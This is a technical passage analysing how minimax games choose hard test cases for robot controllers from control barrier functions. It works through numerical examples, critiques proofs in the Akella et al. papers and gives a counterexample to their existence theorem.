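Suppose the true collision distance is 0.175 metres and the robot's top speed is 0.2 metres per second. The obstacle's centre is 0.19 metres ahead, directly between the robot and its goal. With an estimated radius $\hat r$ and a slope of 10, the safety condition limits the approach speed to $10\,(0.19 - \hat r)$. The table shows this limit for three estimates and the verdicts on two finished runs, one that came within 0.15 metres of the obstacle's centre and one that stayed 0.20 metres away.

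| Estimated radius (m) | Limit on approach speed (m/s) | Closest approach 0.15 m | Closest approach 0.20 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.90 | pass (wrong) | pass |
| 0.175 | 0.15 | crash | pass |
| 0.25 | −0.60 | crash | crash (wrong) |

With the true radius, the best safe progress towards the goal is 0.15 metres per second, so the obstacle slows the robot by a quarter. With an estimated radius of 0.10, the limit on safe progress exceeds the robot's top speed, so the obstacle appears to have no effect. The tester will undervalue this position and may choose an easier test. Where two obstacles leave a narrow gap, the same error can make a blocked passage look open, so the tester may set an impossible task.

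With a radius of 0.25, the condition requires the robot to retreat at 0.6 metres per second, three times its top speed, so the feasible input set is empty. The game treats an empty set as the hardest possible test. The tester would therefore choose this position, although a real robot could still advance at 0.15 metres per second. The error grows with the slope. At a slope of 100, the value in the 2020 simulations, an error of one centimetre in the radius changes the permitted speed by one metre per second.

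An error in the goal's estimated radius affects when the robot counts as having arrived, but not where the obstacle goes, because the radius only adds a constant to the distance function and leaves the rate of progress unchanged. A tester who relies on the estimates will record arrival too early if the estimated goal is too large, and will miss collisions if the estimated obstacle is too small. The linear program is biased toward both errors, which make the robot seem to perform better than it does.

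In the 2020 case study, the estimate also determines what counts as a crash, because a simulation with a moving obstacle ends when $h^*$ for the obstacle falls to zero. The game also uses 0.175 as the minimum distance between the robot's present position and the position the game chooses for the obstacle. A second robot, acting as the obstacle, then drives towards that position. The game may therefore send the obstacle to a point where the estimated barrier is exactly zero, and if the obstacle gets there before the tested robot has moved, the run ends as a crash. If robots touch only at a smaller distance, some recorded crashes may have involved no contact. Akella and colleagues are careful to describe the result as a violation with respect to the estimated function. A tester who knows the real collision distance can avoid the problem by using the estimate only to choose tests and computing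 the robustness of each finished run from the specification itself.

### Conditions that make a learned function valid

In *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, Robey, Hu and colleagues (2020) asked what recordings would be enough to learn a true barrier function. Their method needs an exact control-affine model and recordings of both inputs and states. It draws a small ball around each recorded state, treats the union of these balls as the region to certify, and samples points from a thin layer around that region to serve as unsafe examples. A computer can generate these examples, so nobody has to drive the robot into unsafe states.

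The learned function must then meet three requirements, each with a margin. It must be at least $\gamma_{\text{safe}}$ at the safe points, excluding those too near the edge, and at most $-\gamma_{\text{unsafe}}$ at the points in the layer. It must also satisfy the barrier condition by a margin of $\gamma_{\text{dyn}}$ at each recorded state-input pair. Among the functions that meet these requirements, the method selects the one with the smallest norm, which favours smooth functions. The 2020 testing program does not minimise the norm and instead rewards large values.

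The margins extend the result from the samples to the points between them. In a two-dimensional example, Robey and colleagues placed samples so that every point of the region was within 0.0167 of one, and set $\gamma_{\text{safe}} = 0.1$. If the function's Lipschitz constant is at most 6, meaning it changes by no more than 6 per unit of distance, it can fall by at most 0.1 between any point and the nearest sample, so it cannot become negative. The same reasoning covers the layer and the barrier condition. With $\gamma_{\text{dyn}} = 0.01$, the expression in the barrier condition may change by only 0.6 per unit of distance. They computed these rates for their learned function and confirmed that the conditions held.

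The number of samples grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. At a spacing of 0.0167, a unit square takes about 3,600 points. For testing, the function must also depend on the obstacle's position, which adds two coordinates and raises the count to about 13 million. Using the robot's position relative to the obstacle avoids this increase, but only if the safety requirement depends on nothing else.

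The learned region can also be much smaller than the true one. In the two-dimensional example, every state with both coordinates at most 1 was safe, but the method certified only a ring with radii of about 0.23 and 0.4, around the circular paths of the demonstrations. This is acceptable for a controller, since staying in the ring is safe. In a testing game, the ring's edges would act as false safety boundaries, and the tester would overrate obstacles near them. A valid function of this kind also wouldn't restore the 2020 theorem, which requires the learned region to equal the specified one, not just lie inside it.

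An exact model is hard for a tester to obtain. In *Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions from Safe Expert Demonstrations*, Lindemann, Robey and colleagues (2021) require only an approximate model with known error bounds. They also allow imperfect measurements, such as camera images, as long as each measurement corresponds to a single state and the error in estimating that state has a known bound. They tested the method in the driving simulator CARLA. The method still imposes the conditions on density and smoothness, and fewer functions can satisfy them as the permitted error grows.

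### Learning from a single run

If the specification already has a robustness value, one good run can be enough. Akella, Badithela and colleagues (2023), in *Lipschitz Continuity of Signal Temporal Logic Robustness Measures*, take a successful run $s$ with robustness $\rho$ and define

$$h(x,t) = \rho^2 - L^2\,\lVert x - s(t)\rVert^2$$

where $L$ limits how fast robustness can change as the trajectory shifts. The function is non-negative inside a tube of radius $\rho / L$ around the recorded run, and any trajectory that stays in the tube satisfies the formula. For the detour around the obstacle at $(4,0)$, with $L = 1$, the tube would extend one metre to each side of the path.

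The proof that $h$ is a barrier function assumes a control-affine model with unbounded inputs that can push the state in every direction. The experiment uses a unicycle, which has only two inputs for three state variables, so the proof does not cover it. The robot still avoided collisions in all 145 simulated and 15 physical trials on a grid with eight fixed and four moving obstacles, though in two physical trials it ran out of time before reaching the goal. These trials were much easier than an adversarial test, because the moving obstacles stopped whenever they came within 0.2 metres of the robot and the planner supplied a new reference path every quarter of a second.

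This method can't replace the linear program, because computing $\rho$ requires the obstacle's radius. The tube also applies to only one arrangement of obstacles. If the tester moves the obstacle to $(4, 3.5)$, the recorded run has a robustness of −0.5 and no longer defines a tube, although a robot could easily pass the obstacle on the other side.

### Inferring what the demonstrator avoided

Some requirements are hard to specify as a region of the state space. Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, give the example of tailgating, which drivers know how to avoid but would struggle to define exactly. Their method needs the dynamics, a set of safe demonstrations and a reference controller that pursues the task without regard for safety, for example by driving straight at the goal. A neural network learns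 to mark the states that simulated runs of this controller visit and the expert avoids. These marks label the training data for a second network, the barrier function, which corrects the reference controller when it is about to act unsafely.

Yang and Sibai tested the resulting controllers on four simulated tasks. They compared these controllers with barrier functions trained on the true safety labels and with the method of Lindemann and colleagues, which labels the boundary of the demonstrated region as unsafe. Each cell gives the percentage of runs that ended in a collision, then the percentage that succeeded.

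| Task | Inverse constraint learning | Boundary labels | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot that sets its velocity | 0.0 / 80.6 | 0.0 / 9.8 | 0.0 / 86.2 |
| Inverted pendulum | 0.2 / 99.8 | 5.0 / 95.0 | 0.6 / 99.4 |
| Car at constant speed | 1.8 / 97.6 | 69.3 / 6.4 | 0.3 / 99.6 |
| Quadrotor | 17.1 / 77.2 | 75.0 / 0.0 | 1.5 / 98.0 |

On the first three tasks, the inferred labels were nearly as good as the true ones, but on the quadrotor they led to more than ten times as many collisions. A shortcut in training caused part of that gap, and without it the collision rate fell to 9.3 per cent. The poor results for boundary labels on the quadrotor are less surprising given the amount of data. Sixty demonstrations of at most 300 steps provide no more than 18,000 states, equivalent to a grid with about five points along each of six dimensions, and the conditions for a valid barrier function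 require far more states.

Inverse constraint learning offers no such guarantee, and it has a problem similar to the radius problem. The first network outputs a score, and the user chooses the threshold above which a state counts as unsafe. Yang and Sibai used thresholds from 0.3 to 0.6 on different tasks and found that performance depended heavily on the choice. They suggest trying several values and keeping the one that performs best on validation data, but measuring that performance requires someone who can recognise a collision.

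For testing, the greater risk is that the demonstrator may avoid a place for reasons unrelated to safety. Yang and Sibai note that if the expert deviates from the reference controller inside the safe region, the method learns too large an unsafe set. In an extreme case, a robot with a memorised detour would swing north even across an empty floor, and the method would classify the straight line to the goal as unsafe. The tester would then mistake the controller's usual behaviour for the specification, even though the test procedure is supposed to be independent of the controller.

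*Discriminative Barrier Functions for Safe Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation* (Vishwakarma, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) needs only recorded states, as the linear program does. A simulated learner tries to imitate the expert while a barrier function is trained to separate the expert's states, labelled safe, from the learner's, labelled unsafe. Some versions of the learner need no explicit model of the dynamics, but all of them train in a simulator. In 20 trials on a physical robot with unfamiliar obstacle layouts, a version that plans ahead had no collisions and reached the goal 13 times. The same planner without the barrier function collided 6 times and never reached the goal. A version without planning also avoided every collision but reached the goal only once, so avoiding collisions is little evidence that the learned safe region is the right size. Vishwakarma and colleagues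 warn that their functions can reject safe behaviour when the demonstrations cover few strategies.

### Why the later method does without estimation

By 2023, Akella and colleagues had dropped the estimation step from their test-synthesis method and instead assumed that each part of the specification comes with a matching barrier function. They call this assumption "not too restrictive", citing earlier work that constructs such functions for signal temporal logic. In the unicycle example, they set both radii by hand.

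For navigation, the 2023 assumption that the region is known is the better choice. A tester can know how wide the goal is without knowing the controller, and someone had to know this in 2020 too, to stop each recording when the robot arrived. Specifying this distance gives the game the exact region its theorem requires. The tester must still check that the robot's inputs can satisfy the barrier condition, which depends on the robot and can't be determined from the specification alone. For requirements like tailgating, where nobody can supply the region, the 2023 assumption leaves the tester without a method.

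## The minimax game that chooses the test parameters

Once the tester has barrier functions for the goals and the safety conditions, one optimisation problem turns the robot's current state $x$ into a test. In 2020, Akella and colleagues wrote it as

$$d^*(x) = \arg\min_{d}\;\max_{u\,\in\,\mathcal{U}(x,d)}\;\sum_i \dot h^F_i(x,u)$$

The sum runs over the goals the robot may choose between. With a single goal, it is the rate of progress towards that goal. The inner maximisation finds the fastest progress the robot could make at this instant with any input in the set $\mathcal{U}(x,d)$. The outer minimisation finds the obstacle position that makes this best case as slow as possible.

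The set $\mathcal{U}(x,d)$ is the feasible input set. It contains every input that the motors can produce and that satisfies all the safety barrier conditions:

$$\mathcal{U}(x,d) = \big\{u \in \mathcal{U} \;:\; \dot h^G_j(x,d,u) \ge -\alpha_j\big(h^G_j(x,d)\big)\ \text{for every } j\big\}$$

The test parameters $d$ appear only in this set. The 2020 paper assumes that the safety barriers depend on $d$ and the goal barriers do not, so moving the obstacle never changes how much progress a given input brings. The tester can make the task harder only by removing available inputs. The 2023 version also lets the goal barrier depend on $d$, which would allow a tester to move the goal.

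The value of the inner maximisation is the difficulty measure. The lower it is, the harder the test at that state.

### Who moves first and what each side knows

At each instant, the tester chooses $d$ first and the robot then chooses $u$. The tester knows the robot's state, motion model and motor limits, as well as the barrier functions, but not the controller or the input it is about to apply.

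The calculation assumes an ideal robot that knows the obstacle's exact position before it acts, responds without delay and always picks the best input in the feasible set. In the game, the tester plays against this ideal robot, and the formula does not include the actual controller.

In a table of fixed payoffs, a player never does worse by moving second. That can fail here, because one player's move can restrict the other's options. *Convex-Concave Min-Max Stackelberg Games* (Goktas and Greenwald, 2021) gives a small example. One player picks $x$ to minimize $x^2 + y + 1$, and the other picks $y$ to maximize it. Both numbers must lie between −1 and 1, and their sum must not exceed zero. If $x$ is chosen first, the best choice is $x = 1/2$, the reply is $y = -1/2$, and the value is 3/4. If $y$ is chosen first, the best choice is $y = 1$, which forces $x = -1$, and the value is 3. Each player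 does better by moving first, because the second player's choice is limited by the shared constraint.

The robot game has the same structure. If the robot could commit to driving at full speed before the tester placed the obstacle, the tester would have to place it out of the way to keep that input safe. The robot would then always make full progress. The game produces a test only if the tester moves first. Economists call a game with this fixed order a Stackelberg game.

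*Convex-Concave Zero-sum Markov Stackelberg Games* (2024) uses the same kind of game to train the robot rather than test it. The obstacles move to keep the robot from its target, and the robot learned stronger policies when the two sides moved in sequence than when they moved simultaneously.

### One obstacle on the way to the goal

In this example, a robot at $(0,0)$ sets its own velocity, with a top speed of 0.2 metres per second in any direction. The goal is centred at $(1,0)$, and the obstacle is centred $s$ metres ahead on the straight line to the goal. The robot must stay at least 0.175 metres from the obstacle's centre, and the slope $\beta$ of the barrier condition is 100, as in the 2020 simulations.

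If $u_x$ is the robot's speed towards the goal, then $\dot h^F = u_x$ and $\dot h^G = -u_x$. The safety condition becomes

$$u_x \le 100\,(s - 0.175)$$

The best safe progress is the smaller of this limit and the top speed:

| Distance to obstacle's centre (m) | Limit on approach speed (m/s) | Best safe progress (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.250 | 7.5 | 0.2 |
| 0.177 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.176 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
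| 0.175 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.173 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| 0.172 | −0.3 | no safe input |

At 0.177 metres, the obstacle has no effect on the score. At 0.176 metres, it halves the robot's progress. At 0.175 metres, it stops progress altogether: the robot can still move sideways, but that brings it no closer to the goal at that instant. At 0.173 metres, the obstacle already overlaps the forbidden distance, and only a full-speed retreat satisfies the condition. At smaller distances, the condition requires a faster retreat than the motors can deliver.

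For a general radius $r$ and top speed $v$, the obstacle starts to slow the robot at a distance of $r + v/\beta$, and the safe inputs run out below $r - v/\beta$. The slope therefore sets the width of the zone in which the tester's choice makes any difference:

| Slope $\beta$ | Obstacle starts to matter at (m) | Safe inputs run out below (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.375 | never |
| 10 | 0.195 | 0.155 |
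| 100 | 0.177 | 0.173 |

The "never" in the top row shows that "safe" is a loose term once the robot is inside the forbidden distance, where the barrier condition requires only that the robot recover at a certain rate. With a slope of 1, the required retreat speed is at most 0.175 metres per second, even when an obstacle is almost touching the robot. The robot can retreat that fast, so the feasible input set is not empty even though the robot has already violated its specification.

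A slope of 100 also makes the hardest position difficult to find by gradual improvement. The payoff $\dot h^F$ does not contain $d$, so a search that followed its slope would never move the obstacle. Goktas and Greenwald demonstrate a similar failure in their example, where such a search swings back and forth around $x = 0$ and never settles on the best choice, $1/2$. They instead follow the slope of the value after the other player's best reply. In the robot game, that value changes by 0.1 metres per second for each millimetre the obstacle moves between 0.173 and 0.177 metres. Beyond 0.177 metres, it is flat in every direction, so a search that starts with the obstacle half a metre away has no slope to follow.

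The same sensitivity undermines a shortcut that Akella and colleagues suggest for games that are slow to solve. The solution depends only on the current state, so the tester can solve the game at selected states in advance and interpolate between them. They acknowledge that this gives suboptimal tests, but it can also give tests that are impossible to pass. Suppose that at two neighbouring states the hardest position is 0.175 metres from the robot, in directions 23 degrees apart. Halfway between the states, interpolation averages the two offsets, and because they point in different directions, their average is shorter, at 0.1715 metres. The original positions only block the robot's progress, but at 3.5 millimetres closer no safe input exists, so the robot has failed the test before it moves.

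### When no input is safe

If the feasible input set is empty, the inner maximisation is undefined, so Akella and colleagues assign it a value of minus infinity. Any position that leaves the robot a safe input has a finite value, so the tester always chooses a position that leaves no safe input when such a position exists. The 2023 version replaces minus infinity with a finite number no higher than any achievable rate of progress, which serves the same purpose and makes it easier to prove that a solution exists.

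The convention makes sense for a system that could have avoided reaching a state where no input is safe. A car that enters a narrow street too fast to stop for a pedestrian has no safe input because of an earlier mistake. But the robot in the example can always stop, and stopping satisfies every barrier condition at once as long as the robot is clear of all the fixed obstacles. Its feasible input set can therefore be empty only if an obstacle already overlaps it.

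The 2020 theorem lets $d$ take any value, so the hardest test for this robot is always an obstacle on top of it. The 2020 simulations exclude this by setting a minimum distance of 0.175 metres. Under that rule, the robot always has a safe input, and the hardest obstacle position is 0.175 metres away on the straight line to the goal, where the robot can make no progress. If the obstacle is equally close but at an angle $\varphi$ to that line, the robot can slide past and make progress at $0.2\sin\varphi$, which is half its top speed at 30 degrees. The rule also means that the obstacle's distance affects a single-step score only within a ring two millimetres wide.

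A system that cannot stop can run out of safe inputs while it is still clear of every obstacle. For example, a current carries a boat forwards at 0.1 metres per second, and the boat can only push itself sideways. Two rocks lie ahead, one 45 degrees to the left and one 45 degrees to the right, and the boat is exactly at the minimum permitted distance from both. It must move right at 0.1 metres per second or more to stay clear of the left rock, and left at least as fast to stay clear of the right rock, so no input keeps it clear of both.

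*Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (Cohen, Lavretsky and Ames, 2025) gives an exact test for such conflicts. Each barrier condition has the form $c_i + \mathbf{d}_i^\top u \ge 0$, where $\mathbf{d}_i$ describes how the input affects the barrier and is unrelated to the test parameters. The conditions are compatible exactly when, for every set of non-negative weights that makes the input terms cancel, the weighted sum of the constants is non-negative. For the boat, the conditions are $-0.07 - 0.71u \ge 0$ and $-0.07 + 0.71u \ge 0$. Adding them cancels the input and leaves $-0.14 \ge 0$, which is false, so no amount of sideways thrust can satisfy both conditions.

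Cohen and colleagues also identify a family of conditions that never conflict. If the inputs are unlimited and can steer several quantities independently, a system can always keep each quantity between its own upper and lower bounds. Their result does not cover limited inputs, which every real robot has. *Compositions of Multiple Control Barrier Functions Under Input Constraints* (2022) shows by example that when inputs are limited, barrier functions that are each valid alone may be impossible to satisfy together.

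### The theorem and the negated specification

The 2020 theorem links the game to failure. The specification asks the robot to reach at least one goal $\phi_i$ and to maintain every safety condition $\omega_j$. Its negation is

$$\Big[\bigwedge_i \mathbf{G}\,\neg\phi_i\Big] \;\vee\; \Big[\bigvee_j \mathbf{F}\,\neg\omega_j\Big]$$

A run fails the specification exactly when it satisfies this negation, meaning that the robot either never reaches any of its goals or breaks at least one safety condition at some moment. The theorem describes the game's solution as a sequence of tests "designed to ensure" that the negation comes true. This wording is weaker than a guarantee, and the proof shows why Akella and colleagues chose it.

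The proof has two cases, depending on whether the tester can find a $d$ that leaves no safe input. If the tester can, the minus-infinity convention makes such a $d$ the solution of the game, and the proof is meant to show that the robot is driven towards a safety violation. Otherwise, the solution is the position with the least possible progress, and the proof is meant to show that the robot never arrives.

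### Making safety impossible

Suppose there is one safety condition, and at every moment the tester can choose a $d$ that leaves no safe input. Whatever the robot does, its barrier then falls faster than the condition permits:

$$\dot h^G < -\alpha(h^G) \quad \text{for every } u \in \mathcal{U}$$

With a linear $\alpha$ of slope $\beta$, this gives $h^G(t) < h^G(0)\,e^{-\beta t}$. The right-hand side approaches zero without reaching it, so the proof shows that the barrier falls below any positive number, but not that it becomes negative. Akella and colleagues acknowledge this and give it as their reason for writing that the tests attempt to force a violation. If the ideal system acts as well as it can, the tests can only bring it arbitrarily close to a violation.

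This premise is hard to meet because, by the definition of a control barrier function, every state has an input that satisfies the function's condition. If the tester has one safety condition and its function really is a barrier function for every $d$, the feasible input set is never empty and this part of the proof never applies. It can apply only where the definition fails. For the robot with a top speed of 0.2, that happens at distances below 0.173 metres, where the specification is already violated, so there is nothing left to prove.

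The constant-speed car from the discussion of estimated barriers is a better candidate. With a slope of 10, it has no safe input when it heads straight at an obstacle with less than 10 centimetres of clearance. Starting from five centimetres, the clearance would take 0.39 seconds to fall below a millimetre under the proof's formula, but the car, moving at one metre per second, would hit the obstacle after 0.05 seconds. A crash would follow whenever every input reduced the barrier at some fixed rate or faster, which is a stronger premise than the proof's.

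With several safety conditions, the feasible set can be empty even if each barrier function is valid alone. Every input then violates some condition, but which one may depend on the input. The proof includes the false claim that at least one particular condition fails for every input. The boat between the rocks is a counterexample, since it can satisfy the left rock's condition by moving right and the right rock's condition by moving left. The robot could violate one condition now and another a moment later, so the argument doesn't show that any single barrier approaches zero.

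The test of Cohen and colleagues partly fixes the problem. For the boat, the input cancels out when the two barriers are added, so their sum falls faster than permitted whatever the input. If the same weights worked throughout the run and all the conditions used the same linear slope, the weighted sum would shrink towards zero, and at least one barrier would have to shrink with it. But the weights generally change as the system moves.

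### Blocking progress

When the robot always has a safe input, the tester can only try to keep it from the goal. Suppose there is one goal, the robot starts outside it, and at every moment some obstacle position would limit the robot's best safe progress toward the goal to zero or less. The minimax solution is always a position at least as bad for the robot. The goal barrier $h^F$, which starts negative, therefore never rises, and the robot never reaches the goal.

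This is the soundest part of the proof, but the 2020 paper assumes only that a trajectory exists along which the tester can block progress. The robot may follow a different trajectory once the tester plays the game's solution. The argument works only if a blocking position exists at every state on the path the robot actually takes.

Where the condition holds, neither the ideal system nor any other controller that obeys the barrier conditions can reach the goal, because no input in the feasible set makes more progress than the best one.

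The worked example meets the condition if the obstacle can move. When the obstacle is 0.175 metres in front of the robot, on the line to the goal, the robot's best safe option is to move sideways at 0.2 metres per second. The obstacle is closer to the goal and has a smaller circle to cover, so it needs a speed of only 0.165 metres per second to stay on the line. The robot can circle the goal forever without getting any nearer.

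The theorem then guarantees that the robot will fail, but the tester learns nothing about the quality of its controller, since every safe controller would fail in the same way. A useful test must leave the ideal system some way to succeed, and in such a test this argument does not guarantee that the actual system will fail.

The tester may also be able to make safety impossible at some moments in a run and only block progress at others. Akella and colleagues acknowledge that they then can't guarantee that the robot never arrives. The robot might move closer to its goal while the tester is threatening its safety, then escape before its barrier gets close to zero.

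### Several goals

The game adds up the rates of progress towards all the goals. The last step of the proof uses the fact that if a sum is zero or less, at least one of its terms must be zero or less:

$$\sum_i \dot h^F_i \le 0 \;\Longrightarrow\; \bigvee_i \big(\dot h^F_i \le 0\big)$$

The implication is correct, but it is too weak to prove the negated specification, which requires the robot to miss every goal. The proof would need $\bigwedge_i$ ("all of them") in place of $\bigvee_i$ ("at least one"). For example, if the robot approaches one goal at a rate of 1 and moves away from another at a rate of 2, the sum is −1. The tester would treat this as the robot moving away from its goals overall, even though it is approaching one that would satisfy its specification.

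This can happen in an ordinary layout, with goals at $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$ and the robot at the origin. Driving towards either goal at 0.2 metres per second brings the robot closer to that goal as fast as it moves away from the other, so the sum stays at zero until the robot arrives about five seconds later. Sideways motion also scores zero at every point on the line between the goals. All obstacle positions that leave the robot a safe input therefore tie, including one in a far corner of the room.

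A tester could avoid the problem by replacing the sum with the largest of the individual rates. If the largest rate is never positive, the robot approaches none of its goals, as the negation requires. The calculation remains easy because the tester can solve the inner problem once for each goal and keep the highest result. In the layout with two goals, a single obstacle would then leave the value at 0.2 because the robot can always turn round. The tester would need a second obstacle to block it. The 2023 paper avoids the issue by allowing only one goal.

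### Obstacles that move

In a time-varying test, the obstacle moves too, and the full rate of change of a safety barrier is

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,h^G(x,d) = \nabla_x h^G\,\big(f(x) + g(x)u\big) + \nabla_d h^G\,\dot d$$

The 2020 proof omits the last term, as do the 2023 safety conditions. Molnar, Kiss and colleagues (2021) included it in what they called an environmental control barrier function, in *Safety-Critical Control with Input Delay in Dynamic Environment*. Their definition requires a suitable input for every rate of environmental change in a known set. Ames co-authored both the 2020 and 2021 papers. Akella's doctoral thesis, *Reliable Controller Synthesis* (2023), which draws on the 2020 and 2023 testing papers, also defines time-varying barrier functions with a term for change over time.

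In the worked example, suppose the obstacle is a second robot, 0.176 metres away and approaching at 0.2 metres per second. The game allows the tested robot to advance at up to 0.1 metres per second. With the extra term, the condition becomes $u_x \le 0.1 - 0.2$, so the robot must retreat at 0.1 or faster. If the obstacle approached at 0.4, the robot would have to retreat at 0.3, which is beyond its top speed, so it would have no safe input. The game's feasible set would still contain several inputs. The ideal system in the game is therefore safe only against obstacles that stand still.

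The omission can also help the robot. The proof relies on the inference from $\dot h^G < -\alpha(h^G)$ that the clearance must shrink, but if the obstacle backs away from the constant-speed car at one metre per second, the clearance stays at five centimetres. The game allows this because all positions that leave no safe input have the same value, minus infinity, so the tester may switch between them even if the switch helps the car.

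Such a switch may also be a jump, in which case $\dot d$ does not exist at that instant. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) describes the same difficulty for a robot whose sensors suddenly reveal a new part of the scene. The corrected condition therefore applies only if the tester limits the obstacle's speed and prevents it from jumping.

This problem does not affect the 2020 paper's argument about blocked progress, because the goal barrier does not depend on $d$. The problem would arise if the tester could also move the goal.

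### The ideal opponent and the actual controller

The game's value is an upper limit on the progress of any controller that obeys the barrier conditions. Actual controllers can make more or less progress than this. For example, a robot driving at 0.2 metres per second when it is 0.1755 metres from the obstacle breaks the condition, which allows only 0.05 metres per second at that distance. If it can stop within half a millimetre, it never touches the forbidden zone, so it is safe even though its progress exceeds the limit.

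Most controllers fall short of the limit, partly because they react late. Molnar and colleagues put typical delays at milliseconds for robots and a few tenths of a second for automated vehicles. The obstacle affects the robot's permitted speed only within a two-millimetre stretch, which the robot crosses in a hundredth of a second at 0.2 metres per second. With a delay of 0.3 seconds, it would travel six centimetres before responding. A real controller must also estimate how fast the obstacle is moving. In Molnar and colleagues' simulated car-following example, a controller that was safe with exact measurements of the vehicle ahead became unsafe with inaccurate ones, and they had to add a margin to make it safe again.

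The game can miss a serious fault in a cautious controller. Suppose the robot stops whenever anything comes within 0.3 metres. An obstacle 0.25 metres away on the line to the goal would freeze it indefinitely, even though it could drive round. That position has a value of 0.2 in the game, the same as an empty room. If the tester may place the obstacle as close as 0.03 metres to the robot's path, the solution may still expose the fault by chance. But if the obstacle must stay at least 0.2 metres from the robot, every permitted position has the same value, so the tester has no reason to choose the one that would make the robot freeze.

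## When a hardest test exists, and how far ahead the game looks

By 2023, Akella and colleagues had moved from trying to prove that their tests drive a robot towards failure to trying to prove that the game always has a solution. This needs proof because such a game can lack a solution. In the worked example with a slope of 100, suppose a rule keeps the obstacle strictly more than 0.175 metres from the robot. An obstacle on the line to the goal at 0.176 metres cuts the robot's best progress to 0.1 metres per second, and one at 0.1751 metres cuts it to 0.01. However close the obstacle is, the rule allows a slightly nearer position that is harder, so there is no hardest test.

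### The difficulty measure

The 2023 version of the difficulty measure is

$$M(x,d) = \begin{cases}\displaystyle\max_{u\,\in\,\mathcal{U}(x,d)} \dot h^F(x,d,u) & \text{if some input is safe}\\[4pt] m & \text{if no input is safe}\end{cases}$$

and the tester chooses the $d$ that minimises it. The floor value $m$, which replaces the minus infinity of 2020, must be no greater than any rate of progress possible in any state and under any test. For a robot with a top speed of 0.2 metres per second, −0.2 would do.

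Setting $m$ strictly lower is safer. With the obstacle 0.173 metres ahead, the robot's only safe input is a full-speed retreat, which scores −0.2. If $m$ were also −0.2, the tester couldn't distinguish this position from one with no safe input. Akella and colleagues use −5 in the unicycle example, where the robot's lowest possible rate is about −1.1.

They call a test realizable if the minimisation has a solution, and maximally difficult if it minimises $M$. Any solution is therefore maximally difficult by definition. Neither term implies that a robot could pass the test or that a moving obstacle could get into position in time.

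### The existence proof

The theorem for continuous time rests on three assumptions:

- The state space and the set of permitted tests are compact, which here means that they are bounded and include their own edges.
- The permitted inputs form a polytope, a bounded region with flat sides, such as a box with a separate limit for each motor.
- The barrier functions are continuously differentiable in both the state and the test parameters.

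The first assumption rules out the missing edge in the opening example. The second excludes a robot with the same top speed in every direction because its inputs form a disc, but a polygon with many sides approximates the disc closely enough.

The proof then splits into two cases. If some permitted $d$ leaves the robot no safe input, that $d$ scores $m$. No test can score lower, so $d$ is a hardest test and the proof is finished.

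If every permitted $d$ leaves a safe input, the inner maximisation is a linear program:

$$\max_{u}\; c_0(d) + c(d)^\top u \quad\text{subject to}\quad Au \le b,\;\; C(d)\,u \le k(d)$$

The first set of constraints contains the motor limits, and the second contains the safety conditions. The problem is difficult because the set of safe inputs changes with $d$ and may do so abruptly. Linear-programming duality moves the constraints into the payoff by giving each one a multiplier, which is how much the best progress would rise per unit of loosening that constraint. With the obstacle at 0.176 metres, the safety condition limits the approach speed to 0.1. Raising this limit by 0.01 would add 0.01 to the robot's progress, so its multiplier is 1. The motor limit has a multiplier of zero because it isn't restricting the robot.

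With multipliers $\lambda$ for the motor limits and $\mu$ for the safety conditions, the game becomes

$$\min_{d,\;\lambda \ge 0,\;\mu \ge 0}\;\max_{u\,\in\,\mathcal{U}}\; c_0(d) + c(d)^\top u + \lambda^\top(b - Au) + \mu^\top\big(k(d) - C(d)u\big)$$

Now $u$ ranges over a fixed set. A standard theorem guarantees a solution if the payoff is continuous and every variable ranges over a compact set. The sets for $d$ and $u$ are compact, but the multipliers have no upper limit, so Akella and colleagues need a single bound on them that works for every test.

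### One bound for every multiplier

They argue that each $d$ has a safe input, so its multipliers are finite, and that a common bound must therefore exist. Otherwise, they write, some $d$ would have a multiplier tending to infinity, which would make its inner problem infeasible. This does not follow, because the multipliers can be finite for each $d$ and still be unbounded over all $d$.

A small system shows that the theorem itself can fail. Its state has two parts: $x$, which changes at a rate $u$ between −1 and 1, and $z$, which rises at a constant rate of 1. Let

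$$h^F = x + dz, \qquad h^G = -dx, \qquad \alpha(s) = s, \qquad d \in [0,1]$$

With $x$ and $z$ confined to the interval from −1 to 1, both functions are valid barrier functions and all three assumptions hold. At $x = 0$, the rate of progress is $u + d$ and the safety condition is $-du \ge 0$. If $d$ is positive, no positive input satisfies the condition, so the best choice is $u = 0$ and the difficulty measure equals $d$. If $d = 0$, the condition becomes $0 \ge 0$, which every input satisfies, so the system can use $u = 1$ and the measure jumps to 1.

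| $d$ | Difficulty measure | Multiplier on the safety condition |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 100 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

The tester can bring the measure arbitrarily close to zero but never to zero, so there is no hardest test. For positive $d$ the multiplier is $1/d$, which is finite but has no upper bound. Imposing a bound gives the wrong answer. With a limit of 100, the solution to the dual problem is $d = 0.01$, although $d = 0.005$ is a harder test.

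Multipliers can also grow without limit in an ordinary scene. Suppose one obstacle is directly north of the robot and another is directly south, both exactly at the minimum distance, and the goal is to the east. The safety conditions forbid only northward and southward motion, so the robot can drive east at full speed. If both obstacles move one degree around the robot towards the east, any eastward motion brings the robot closer to at least one of them, and its best safe progress drops from 0.2 to zero. Each multiplier is then about 29. With a shift of a tenth of a degree, each is about 290.

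A hardest test still exists in that scene, because the robot can always score zero by standing still, and an obstacle directly in its way keeps it from scoring higher. The gap in the proof therefore matters little for the robots in the worked examples, but it matters more for systems that cannot stop or when the tester can also change the goal.

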